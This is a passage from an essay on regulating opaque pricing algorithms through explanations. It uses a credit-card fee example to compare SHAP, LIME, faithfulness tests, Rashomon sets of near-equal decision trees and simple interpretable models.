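The credits distinguish an issuer that charges only for low savings from one that charges only for late payments when the correlation is broken, but the two issuers look much alike when it is kept. An issuer whose whole surcharge is suspicious could submit a report that credits 40% of it to a respectable variable, and the report would accurately state the observational SHAP values. Those values would also give credit to savings for an issuer that ignores savings. A report labeled only "SHAP" could contain either set of figures.

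The credit of 4 contains information because late payers pay more on average. If the second characteristic were sex instead of late payments, a credit for sex would reveal a gap between men and women even though the algorithm never received that variable. Chen and colleagues suggest using observational values to detect such bias. But average fees reveal the gap more directly. Customers with a late payment pay $118 on average and those without pay $102, a difference of $16 that is not apparent from a credit of 4.

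Breaking correlations has a drawback too, since it tests the algorithm on combinations of characteristics that rarely occur. The credits are also specific to one model. Across 20 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that make the same predictions and found that at least one of the top three SHAP characteristics differed in 76.8% of the pairs.

### The same approximation in different neighbourhoods

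Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, have a more general account of why methods differ. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, do the same job, which is to find the linear model that comes closest to the black box around one case. In their notation, the explanation is

g* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over ξ drawn from Z.

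Here f is the algorithm, G is the set of simple models a method can choose from, x₀ is the customer, and ξ is a random change to that customer. The methods differ in the neighbourhood Z, which determines which changes the program tries and how often, and in the loss ℓ, which measures how far the simple model is from the algorithm. LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion (which tests characteristics one at a time) switch characteristics off and compare outputs. Gradient methods compare slopes, or how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly.

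A difference in neighbourhood alone can make LIME and KernelSHAP disagree. Suppose an issuer adds $20 only for customers who have both low savings and a late payment. LIME gives most weight to variants that keep most of the customer's characteristics. Switching off either characteristic removes the whole surcharge, so with a narrow neighbourhood LIME gives each a coefficient of 20. KernelSHAP also gives heavy weight to variants with nearly everything switched off, and its credits must add up to the total, so each characteristic gets 10 when the baseline is a customer who has neither. The customer would save $20 by fixing either problem, which is what LIME measures here, whereas KernelSHAP divides the $20 between the two problems.

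Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Each model in G has a largest error over all possible inputs, and d is the smallest of these largest errors. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. They prove this by finding an input that the explanation gets wrong by at least d, which must exist by the definition of d, and building a neighbourhood around it.

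The original card fee, 100 + 10·S + 10·L, illustrates this for trees with one question. Any such tree has to give a single price to two groups whose fees are $10 apart, so it is wrong by at least $5 for somebody. A reviewer who tested the savings tree only on customers with both characteristics or neither would see errors of just $1 and think the tree excellent. But the theorem doesn't guarantee any error when the black box is in G, because d is then zero. It also guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and no seller might ever meet the customers in it.

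To choose among the methods, Han and colleagues propose a sanity check. If the black box is itself a simple model of the kind the method fits, the method should return that model. For continuous inputs, gradient methods such as SmoothGrad pass. LIME and KernelSHAP fail because they return the slope multiplied by the customer's value. If a fee falls by $1 for every $10,000 of income, SmoothGrad returns −1 for a customer who earns $60,000, while KernelSHAP returns −6. For yes-or-no inputs, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion. For inputs with several separate values, such as the number of cards a customer holds, they recommend none of the eight methods. A customer file usually contains all three types of input, so their advice doesn't identify one method for a whole pricing algorithm.

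### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues named these conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; journal version 2024). They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four said that raw scores from different methods are not comparable, so they looked at which characteristics ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

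Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Four of them compare the top k characteristics on two lists. Suppose two methods explain one card fee as follows, where a plus marks a characteristic that raises the fee.

| Rank | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low savings (+) | Low savings (+) |
| 2 | Late payment (+) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Income (−) | Postcode (+) |
| 4 | Age (+) | Age (−) |

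Feature agreement is the share of the k characteristics that appear on both lists, here 3/4. Rank agreement counts only those in the same position (low savings and age), which gives 2/4. Sign agreement counts those with the same sign (low savings and income), also 2/4. Signed rank agreement counts only those with the same position and sign (low savings), which gives 1/4. The remaining measures apply to any set of characteristics the user cares about. Rank correlation ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order.

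The researchers applied six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods) to records of 4,937 criminal defendants, 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They ran each method until its results stabilized, or with far more samples than usual, so sampling noise cannot explain much of the disagreement. On a neural network for the defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the characteristics for several people. Disagreement was sometimes stronger for the loan applicants, whose records had twenty characteristics, compared with seven for the defendants. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. On photographs, however, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top image regions.

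Some of these measures are easier to score well on than they look. Two lists of five characteristics drawn from the seven in the defendants' records must share at least three, so their feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average about 0.71. Krishna and colleagues treat anything below 0.75 as a real disagreement. Rank agreement is more informative here, because random lists would average only about 0.14.

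They then showed five pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 practitioners, about half of whom had taken part in the interviews, and asked which they would rely on. The practitioners chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was in a pair, and Gradient times Input, one of the gradient methods, 7% of the time. In 33% of cases they cited the method's theory or how recent it was, in 32% they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP were better for data in tables. Fourteen had met the problem in their own work. Half of those used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no clear approach, and 14% used a measure such as fidelity. Choosing by intuition is especially risky for a regulator, who would tend to discard the surprising variables she is looking for.

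*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten variables but only one of their top three. The variable LIME ranked first, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. When the study kept the method fixed and compared five different models, the top-ten lists overlapped by 86% on average and their order was much more alike. Changing the explanation method therefore changed the order more than changing the model did. A regulator who asks for ten variables would get similar lists from LIME and SHAP, but would get different answers when asking for the "main" variable.

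Parashar, Chaudhary and Pandey (2026) also compare LIME and SHAP on a single model. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026), this comparison measures agreement by the overlap between the characteristics that each method scores highly. Any such score needs to be reported with the number of characteristics compared, since in the credit-risk figures the same two methods overlap by 80% at ten characteristics and by 33% at three.

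Patel studied how an explanation changes when only the way a variable is recorded changes. He trained a random forest to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Then, without retraining it, he replaced each exact age with the midpoint of an age band, drawing the bands in six different ways. KernelSHAP's figure for age changed by more than its run-to-run noise in all six cases, and LIME's in only two. Between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP figures without any change in their classification, although the ranking of characteristics hardly changed.

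Patel's analysis of KernelSHAP supports the view that the methods answer different questions. He proves that explaining the forest with banded ages is the same as explaining the original forest for a person of the rounded age, against a background of people with rounded ages. The apparent instability is therefore partly a correct answer about a slightly different person. LIME's results in the other four tests fit this view less well, because changes no larger than the noise don't answer a different question about age. A reviewer who had not measured the noise could easily have mistaken those changes for a finding.

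### Tests of faithfulness disagree too

A reviewer can score conflicting explanations for faithfulness, meaning how accurately each represents the algorithm's behaviour for that customer. Han and colleagues found that the scores depend on how the test changes the inputs, and that each method did best on the kind of change it was built for. On a neural network that predicts life expectancy, LIME and KernelSHAP did best when the test replaced inputs with zeros, and SmoothGrad did best when the test added random noise to them.

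*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three common tests. Infidelity uses an explanation's scores to predict how the output will change when the inputs change, and measures the average squared error. Sufficiency keeps only the characteristics the explanation names and checks whether the output stays about the same. Comprehensiveness removes those characteristics and checks whether the output falls. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

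In a variant of the card fee example, sufficiency and comprehensiveness favour different explanations. Suppose an issuer charges $100, plus $20 for anyone who has low savings, a late payment or both, plus $5 for filling in the form after midnight. A customer with all three characteristics pays $125. In one explanation the key variable is low savings, and in another it is the time of night. If the reviewer keeps only low savings, the fee is $120, but if she keeps only the time of night, it is $105, so sufficiency favours low savings. If she removes low savings, the fee stays at $125 because the late payment triggers the same surcharge. Removing the time of night lowers it to $120, so comprehensiveness favours the time of night. Both tests describe the algorithm correctly, since low savings is enough to trigger the $20 surcharge but removing it doesn't lower this customer's fee.

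Experiments on real models show the same problem. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared measures of faithfulness on tabular data and found that they disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that one measure often ranks a method highest while another ranks it lowest, and recommends publishing several measures together with their disagreements. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed grading the measures by diagnosticity, the probability that a measure prefers the more faithful of two explanations, but this requires pairs in which the more faithful explanation is already known. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that the true scores are usually unavailable, so the measures give only a rough idea of quality.

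Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers should expect this. A faithful explanation has to be accurate, but a list of characteristics has no definite claim to check for accuracy. It could mean that the price depends on those characteristics, or that they are enough to produce it. Whoever uses the list has to supply the claim before a test can be right or wrong for it. If they are correct, the tests, like the methods, answer different questions, and a reviewer cannot avoid choosing a question by relying on a metric.

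Taken too far, the view would excuse any explanation, since a bad one could always be defended as answering a different question. A reasonable limit is to require the seller to restate each figure as a claim about prices. For the fee of 100 + 20·S, LIME's figure of 20 means that this customer would pay $20 less if the file showed normal savings, which anyone with a copy of the algorithm can check. Some explanations may be impossible to restate this precisely. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that common local explanations are not informative about an algorithm unless the user can assume that it is simple or robust.

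### The law seldom names the comparison

If the question has to be stated first, a regulator would naturally look for it in the law. American rules on credit denials are more specific than most. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons, and the official interpretation requires them to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A similar rule for prices would require the issuer to use the Shapley calculation that breaks the correlation, because a notice based on credits of 6 and 4 could name a late payment that the algorithm never used.

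The rule does not specify what to compare the applicant with. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the official interpretation requires no single method and gives two examples: the average of all applicants and the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose an applicant scores 40 points for payment history and 20 for savings. If all applicants average 70 and 35, the larger shortfall is in payment history, 30 points against 15. If applicants who only just passed average 50 and 38, the larger shortfall is in savings, 18 points against 10. The lender could give either as the main reason and still be following an official example. Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed another comparison, which uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and a reference profile that the lender would approve.

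A regulator has even less to work with when reviewing prices, because there is no pass mark. With the fee of 100 + 20·S, low savings contributes $20 compared with a customer who has normal savings, $10 compared with the average customer, and nothing compared with another customer who has low savings. An issuer that may choose the reference customer could therefore remove the suspicious characteristic from its list without reporting a false figure. To prevent that, the regulator has to name the reference customer before the issuer runs the test, and also specify whether the explanation should cover one price or the whole market and whether it should keep the correlations between characteristics.

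## Report every explanation that fits about equally well

A regulator can specify the question, the customers and the comparison in advance and still get two answers. The tree based on savings and the tree based on late payments address the same question about the same customers, use the same method, and fit about equally well. In their 2022 draft, Bar-Gill and his co-authors suggest that a regulator in this position run several protocols and look at more than one model from each, perhaps the top three.

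This advice works well for the card fee. Of the top two one-question trees, one splits on savings and the other on late payments, and LASSO keeps both characteristics. A reviewer who follows the advice will therefore see low savings whichever tree comes first, and the issuer can no longer get a safe harbour just because the software returned the tree that splits on late payments.

Three models may be far too few for a real protocol, though. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, there are about 758 million ways to fill the seven places in a full three-layer tree without repeating a question on any branch. If one in a million of those trees fits almost as well as the best, a reviewer who reads three leaves 755 unread. Computer scientists, many of them in Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University, have written programs that find all such trees, which makes it possible to report them all.

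### What belongs in the set

The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many different models can fit the same data about equally well and give different accounts of it. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter in different ways. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the idea a precise form. The analyst chooses a class of models, a measure of loss, a reference model (here the best in the class) and a tolerance ε. The near-equal set is then

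R(ε) = every model in the class whose loss is at most (the best loss) + ε.

For the card fee, the class is trees with one question and the loss is the average squared error. Both trees have the lowest loss, 9, so both are in the set even when ε is zero. A tree with no questions, which predicts the average fee of $110 for everyone, has a loss of 90 and enters the set only when ε reaches 81.

Most of this research fits models to real outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Those outcomes depend partly on luck, whereas a pricing algorithm normally charges identical customers identical prices. Apicella and colleagues cite earlier work in which noisier data tended to produce larger sets of models that fit about equally well, so these sets should be smaller when the models are fitted to a teacher's prices. A pricing algorithm's students tie mainly because a small tree can use only a few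 characteristics, and correlated characteristics can substitute for one another.

Fisher and colleagues have also fitted a near-equal set to a black box, the proprietary program COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect the program, so they fitted a flexible class of models to its scores and calculated how much a model could rely on race and sex while still predicting the scores well. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one well-fitting model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

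### Listing the trees

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to list the whole near-equal set for decision trees. It scores each tree by the share of cases it misclassifies plus a penalty for every leaf (a final group with a single prediction). The program finds the lowest score and sets a limit slightly above it. It then grows trees one question at a time, calculating the score each unfinished tree would get if all its unfinished branches classified their cases perfectly. If even that score is over the limit, the program discards the tree and everything that could grow from it.

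Suppose the best score is 0.10, the limit is 0.11 and each leaf adds 0.01 to a tree's score. An unfinished tree has four leaves so far, and the finished ones already misclassify 8% of all cases. Its score will be at least 0.12, which is over the limit, so the program doesn't have to examine its descendants, which may number in the millions.

In 46 seconds, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees that fit a small benchmark called Monk2 about equally well. Xin and colleagues also reran ordinary tree programs on different parts of the data and got about 20,000 distinct trees, most of them outside this set. A reviewer who reruns a protocol will therefore see only a tiny part of the set, and how often a tree comes up in 100 runs is a poor guide to how many others fit as well.

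TreeFARMS finds trees that sort cases into classes, but a regulator needs trees that predict prices. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden et al., 2025) introduced SORTD, a program that can find both kinds. It also lists trees from best to worst, so a reviewer can stop at any point and know that she has seen the best ones, without choosing ε first.

Speed was still a problem with hundreds of characteristics. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) timed the two programs against their own, PRAXIS, using trees with up to five layers and a tolerance of 3%.

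| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no characteristics | TreeFARMS | SORTD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | did not finish | 18 hours | 26 seconds |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours | 35 seconds |

To save time, PRAXIS tests each possible question by completing the tree with a fast method that is good but not necessarily optimal, and drops the question if the result is over the limit. Every tree it returns meets the limit, but it can miss some. On every dataset where Heile and colleagues could check, it found at least 98% of the set on average. If PRAXIS finds a near-equal tree that doesn't use low savings, a reviewer has proof that one exists. If it finds none, she still needs an exact program to show that every near-equal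 tree uses low savings.

All three programs take yes-or-no characteristics, so someone has to turn income into bands before the search begins. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) shows that coarse bands can hide near-equal trees and even important variables, so a regulator should not let the seller choose the bands. The paper's program, also called ArborEnum, searches over every possible dividing point. On a bank dataset with 9,530 dividing points, the exact version took almost six hours and the fastest approximate version took six seconds. Another version starts with few dividing points and adds more. It usually found the important variables early, but on some datasets new variables were still appearing late in the run.

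### A lowest and highest importance for each variable

Nobody can read 100 million trees, so the set needs a summary. Fisher and colleagues start with permutation importance, which they express as the model's loss after scrambling a variable divided by its loss before. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the variable. They then find the lowest and highest ratios among the models in the near-equal set and call this range model class reliance.

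For the card fee, the tree on savings has an average squared error of 9. Scrambling savings makes its predictions of $101 and $119 unrelated to the actual fees, and the error rises to 90 + 81 = 171. Its reliance on savings is 171/9 = 19. The tree on late payments ignores savings, so its reliance on savings is 1. Across the set, reliance on savings therefore ranges from 1 (none) to 19 (complete), and the range for late payments is the same.

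The ratio can't be computed for a student that copies the teacher perfectly, because it would mean dividing by an original loss of zero, so the difference in loss is safer here. Scrambling savings adds 162 to the error of one tree and nothing to the error of the other. Scrambling savings in the algorithm itself changes its fees by an average squared amount of 50, which is within that range but not close to either tree's value.

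Fisher and colleagues also describe a conditional version, which measures how much a model relies on information in one variable that the others don't supply. For the card fee, the reviewer would scramble savings only among customers with the same payment record. The savings tree's error then rises to 41.4 instead of 171, which is 4.6 times its original error, because most customers get the same savings entry back. The lower end of the range is still 1, since the tree on late payments doesn't use savings.

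With only a separate range for each variable, the reviewer could not rule out a near-equal tree that relies on neither characteristic, or one that relies on both. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) solves this by recording each model's reliance on all variables together, as one point in a cloud. The card fee's cloud has two points, (19, 1) and (1, 19). Every near-equal tree relies on exactly one of the two characteristics, so an accurate report would name "savings or late payment".

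On real data the ranges are often more informative. Xin and colleagues calculated them exactly for a survey about coupons for bars. Two variables that record how often people go to bars had the highest minimum and maximum reliance, so every near-equal tree depended on them. For COMPAS, variables about previous offences were very important in some near-equal trees.

The ranges can also change with the data. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that existing measures of variable importance across models that fit about equally well are unstable under reasonable changes to the dataset. A reviewer can make the ranges more stable by pricing more artificial customers, but they would still depend on the population she chose.

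### Keeping only what all the models agree on

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose reporting only the statements that hold for every good model. The report ranks income above age if all the good models do, and leaves the two unranked if the models disagree. The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unordered.

They illustrate the method with an invented problem in which two correlated inputs matter equally, a third matters less and a fourth is irrelevant. They trained five neural networks and used SHAP to explain one prediction from each. Four of the explanations ranked the second input above the first, and the other reversed them, though it came from the second most accurate network. Averaging the explanations wrongly puts the second input above the first, but a standard measure of consensus gave that ranking a high score,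 0.87 out of 1. The partial order leaves the first two inputs unranked relative to each other and puts both above the third and fourth.

Averaging would mislead a regulator just as much. If 90 of 100 trees that fit about equally well use late payments and 10 use low savings, the average makes savings look minor. But the count may only reflect how many ways there are to complete a tree that starts with late payments without noticeably worsening its fit. Laberge and colleagues prove that their method never contradicts the averaged rankings, and only leaves unranked some pairs that the averages rank.

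They add that users may rely on background knowledge to decide which of two unranked variables is more important. That is reasonable advice for a scientist, but a card issuer would readily use its background knowledge to choose late payments as the more important variable. In a legal review, an unranked pair should stay unranked until someone tests the algorithm further.

A list of the characteristics that appear in every near-equal tree can also be empty, as it is for the card fee, because the two trees have no characteristic in common. An issuer could submit that empty list and truthfully claim that no suspicious characteristic is essential to its prices, but by the same test late payments are not essential either. The remedy is to look for agreement on combinations of variables as well as on single ones. In both trees, the fee depends on either savings or late payments, which rules out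 every other characteristic in the customer file as the main one.

Agreement between models can also come from the explanation method. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models on wine-quality data, one of two datasets they used, and kept the 27 whose squared error was within 15% of the lowest. LIME gave the same top variable for almost every pair of these models, while SHAP gave different ones in 12% of comparisons. Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether the models really agreed or LIME made different models look alike. SHAP's disagreements were no more reliable, since in about two-thirds of them the models failed a check of whether each was more sensitive than the other to its own top variable. Shallow trees mostly avoid this difficulty because a reviewer can read the variables directly from the tree.

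### How close is close enough

The tolerance can affect which explanations the report includes. The table shows the fidelity of the two one-question trees under four versions of the card fee, and which trees a report would include at each of two tolerances, measured in percentage points of fidelity.

| Fee | Tree on savings | Tree on late payments | Within 1 point | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
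| 100 + 10·S + 10·L | 90% | 90% | both | both |
| 100 + 10.10·S + 9.90·L | 90.2% | 89.8% | both | both |
| 100 + 11·S + 9·L | 91.9% | 87.9% | savings only | both |
| 100 + 20·S | 100% | 64% | savings only | savings only |

The ten-cent shift in the second row was enough to make Hooker's method report only low savings, but a near-equal report includes both trees at either tolerance. The third row is the difficult one because the choice between a tolerance of 1 point and 5 points determines whether the issuer can show a harmless tree. No sensible tolerance would admit the tree on late payments in the last row, which addresses the common worry that a near-equal set lets in any explanation.

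A rule that sets a 5% tolerance must also specify what the 5% is a percentage of. Fisher and colleagues add a fixed amount to the reference loss, while the tree programs usually allow a percentage of the best score. In the third row, the trees differ by only 4 points of fidelity, but their squared errors are 7.29 and 10.89. The second error is 49% larger than the first, so a tolerance of 5% of the best loss would exclude the tree on late payments. When the best student is perfect, as in the last row, any percentage of its loss is zero. Fidelity points are the better unit for a regulator because they mean the same thing for every seller.

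The research offers no standard tolerance. PRAXIS's timings used 3%, Xin and colleagues used 5% and 10% in different experiments, and Spieker and colleagues used 15%. When Spieker and colleagues modelled California house prices, their set stopped growing at 16 models once the tolerance reached about 10%. A plateau like that makes the exact choice matter less, but all 16 models were of one type, and a different collection of candidates might not have produced a plateau.

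Xin and colleagues supply a more principled basis, at least for trees that sort cases into classes. They prove that if someone removes k of the n cases, the best tree for the remaining data is still in the original near-equal set as long as

ε ≥ 2k / (n × the best score),

where ε is a fraction of the best score. With 1,000 customers and a best score of 0.1, protection against the removal of any 10 customers requires a tolerance of 20%. That is more than any of these experiments used, because the proof has to cover the worst possible choice of the 10.

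Instead of fixing ε, the regulator can report the tolerance at which the answer changes. Heile and colleagues designed ArborEnum so that users can widen the tolerance in steps without starting again. For the third row, the regulator would report that low savings is the only explanation up to a tolerance of 4 points and that late payments do almost as well beyond it. Somebody still has to decide whether 4 points is a lot, but a court or an agency can do so openly, after seeing the figure, instead of leaving the decision to the software's default setting.

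### Using a set that nobody can read

A near-equal set can be enormous. For COMPAS, with a low penalty on leaves and a tolerance of 15%, Xin and colleagues report a trillion trees. Arslan and colleagues consider any set larger than a million impractical to analyze.

The explanations in a large set don't necessarily conflict. A million trees could all use the same four characteristics. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights often produced smaller sets of near-equal networks that disagreed more in their predictions, while changing the order of the data generally produced larger sets that disagreed less.

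The top three trees may also be nearly identical. Suppose the last question in the best three-layer tree hardly affects the fit. With 20 characteristics, any of the 18 that the branch has not already used could take its place, so the first 18 trees on the list may differ only in that question. A reviewer who read only the top three would think she had checked for alternatives when she had not. The penalty on leaves helps because a useless question worsens the score, but a wide enough tolerance would still include such trees.

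Arslan and colleagues tested how many trees are enough to rank the variables. They measured a variable's importance by removing it and seeing how much worse the best remaining trees became. The card fee example shows why one tree is a poor basis for the ranking. If the reviewer removes savings, the best one-question tree still has an error of 9 because it can use late payments instead, so savings appears unimportant. If she looks at the best two trees, removing savings leaves the tree on late payments and the tree with no questions. This raises the average error from 9 to 49.5, which shows that savings matters.

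Across 29 datasets, they compared the five most important variables according to the best tree, the best 100 trees and the best 10,000. The best tree's list closely matched that of the best 10,000 (an overlap of at least 0.8 out of 1) on 19 datasets, and the best 100's list did so on 26. The full rankings matched on only 5 datasets for the best tree and 17 for the best 100. A hundred trees therefore seem like a reasonable minimum for identifying the top few variables, but not for ranking them exactly.

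A legal reviewer may not need the full list of near-equal trees. She usually has a particular characteristic in mind, and can fit the best tree that includes it and the best tree that excludes it. If both are within the tolerance, the near-equal set contains trees of both kinds, and she has learned this from two searches instead of listing a trillion trees. Bar-Gill's advice would be stronger if the runner-up were chosen because it leaves out the suspicious characteristic, not because it came second. The reviewer should do the same for the respectable characteristics, so that the issuer can't present "prices can be explained without savings" as a finding about savings alone.

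She also has to decide what to do when the trees conflict. If one near-equal tree with a suspicious characteristic is enough to open an inquiry, some innocent sellers will be investigated. For example, if the correlation were 0.98, an issuer that charges 100 + 20·L and never looks at savings would still have a near-equal tree on savings, with a fidelity of 96%. If the characteristic has to appear in every near-equal tree, she will miss the issuer that charges $10 for low savings. Relying on one tree makes sense for deciding whether to look further, because a mistake takes up only some of the seller's time, but it would be unfair to treat that tree as proof of wrongdoing.

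Some conflicts disappear when the reviewer allows a larger student. Suppose she fits the card fee with a formula that has separate surcharges for savings and late payments. The true formula now fits perfectly. If she moves the savings surcharge x dollars away from $10 and adjusts the rest of the formula to compensate as well as possible, the average squared error is 0.09x². Every formula within 1 point of perfect fidelity therefore has a savings surcharge between $6.84 and $13.16. A formula with no savings surcharge qualifies only if the tolerance is at least 10 points. The reviewer no longer has to choose between savings and late payment, because the formula can include both.

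The larger student works well here because the card fee has only two surcharges. With several hundred correlated characteristics, a student that fits closely enough to rule out the alternatives may be almost as hard to understand as the algorithm it imitates.

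## Require simple pricing rules instead of explanations after the fact

The remedies described so far keep the black box and try to improve explanations of it. If the card issuer provides the explanation, it will prefer one that ends the review. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations made after the fact cannot serve their legal purpose when those giving and receiving them have opposing interests.

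Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that nobody can contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the refusal. An issuer that hands a regulator a list of key variables has the same incentive as the bank.

### What the seller gets to choose

A firm can influence an explanation without falsifying anything, because it chooses the explanation method, the method's settings, the model to be explained, and the reference data that some methods compare each person against.

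Bordt and colleagues show on small public datasets how much these choices can matter. For one person in a census dataset, SHAP attributed much of an income prediction to age, while DiCE, which looks for changes that would reverse a decision, ranked capital gains first. In a German credit dataset, every applicant had more than 100 different explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if", and a bank could choose which one to send. Two models of diabetes patients agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP explained them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. In an invented example with two groups, comparing a person with their own group instead of with everyone shifted almost all the attribution from one variable to the other. Other research has shown that firms can deliberately make explanations look harmless, but the argument doesn't depend on deceit.

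A reviewer who dislikes the issuer's choice of explanation needs grounds for rejecting it. She can rule out a method whose results hardly depend on the model. But Bordt and colleagues think there is no fact about which of two reasonable explanations is more correct, just as there is none about which of two ways of clustering data is more correct. Their argument doesn't need a claim that strong, because even if a regulator could settle the matter by specifying in advance what question the explanation must answer, the issuer gets to settle it when the regulator hasn't.

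A seller's freedom to choose its explanation can make that explanation almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a seller's algorithm adds a surcharge for low savings, and the seller can combine three methods, four settings and two sets of reference data to produce 24 explanations. If each has an independent 10% chance of leaving out low savings, at least one will do so 92% of the time (1 − 0.9^24). Suppose also that half of all sellers have such a surcharge and the others never produce a suspicious list of key variables. If the reviewer picks one explanation at random and finds nothing suspicious, the probability that this seller has the surcharge falls from 50% to 9%. If the seller picks, a clean list lowers it only to 48%. Real explanations overlap, so the seller would have fewer than 24 independent chances to get the one clean list it needs.

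A seller's list of key variables deserves more weight if it includes low savings, because the seller had a strong incentive to submit a different list. Such a list would justify an inquiry, although savings might appear on it only as a proxy for another variable. A list that names no suspect variables should not give the seller a safe harbour.

People often trust a human expert's explanations because an expert who gives bad ones loses that trust over time. Bordt and colleagues point out that this works only if the exchange continues and somebody can test the explanations. A regulator may well review the same issuer every year, but she can't show that its explanations were false if each one it chose was defensible.

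### Models that are simple from the start

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a legislator who wants to leave the firm no discretion has to forbid the black box. Rudin (2018) had already argued for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, without assuming that anyone acts in bad faith. She writes that explanations "must be wrong", because if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box.

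A model that closely matches an algorithm's outputs can also use the wrong variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the reoffending scores from COMPAS and concluded that they depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so including it could have improved the fit of a linear model that captured the effects of those two variables poorly. She prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

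Rudin rejects the usual defence that black boxes are more accurate, at least for data whose columns already have a clear meaning, as they do in most customer files. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, yet simple models predicted default just as well. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Entering that many factors also invites mistakes: if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

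Rudin's explanation for the success of simple models is that when many different models predict an outcome about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. The set of models that perform about equally well should be larger when they predict real outcomes, such as defaults, than when they imitate a black box's prices. The argument therefore favours replacing the black box with a simple model over imitating it.

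She proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever a simple model performs equally well. The weaker one would require a firm that introduces a black box to report how accurate simple models are.

For prices, the effect of Rudin's ban depends on what counts as performance. The surcharge for low savings doesn't help the card issuer predict its costs, but it may well raise profits if customers who give little thought to later charges are also less likely to leave. A rule based on late payments predicts costs as well as the black box does, so the issuer has to give up the black box if performance means predicting costs. If performance means profit, the issuer may keep it because exploiting these customers is profitable. A regulator who adopted the ban would therefore have to exclude such profits from the comparison.

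Under the reporting rule, a firm that wants to keep its black box has a reason to build a poor simple model for comparison. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this. A regulator with the firm's data could also run a program that finds the best decision tree of a given size and check whether that tree is better than the firm's simple model.

### When the tree sets the price

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker demand reproducibility, but not from a tree that replaces the black box. The card fee shows why. If the issuer scraps its formula and sets fees by the tree on late payments, the tree's two predictions, $119 and $101, become the only fees. A customer who pays $119 then does so only because of a late payment, even if the issuer chose this tree over the tree on savings by tossing a coin.

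The choice of tree now also affects what customers pay. Someone with low savings and a clean payment record pays $119 under one tree and $101 under the other. Choosing between them is a pricing decision by the issuer, and a court can hold the issuer responsible for it as it would for any other.

A false claim is also much easier to expose when an issuer says it sets fees by the tree. One customer's $110 bill is enough to disprove the claim if the tree gives a different fee. If the tree only explains the black box with 90% fidelity, the issuer can dismiss the same mismatch as expected error.

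### Trees chosen for the money they earn

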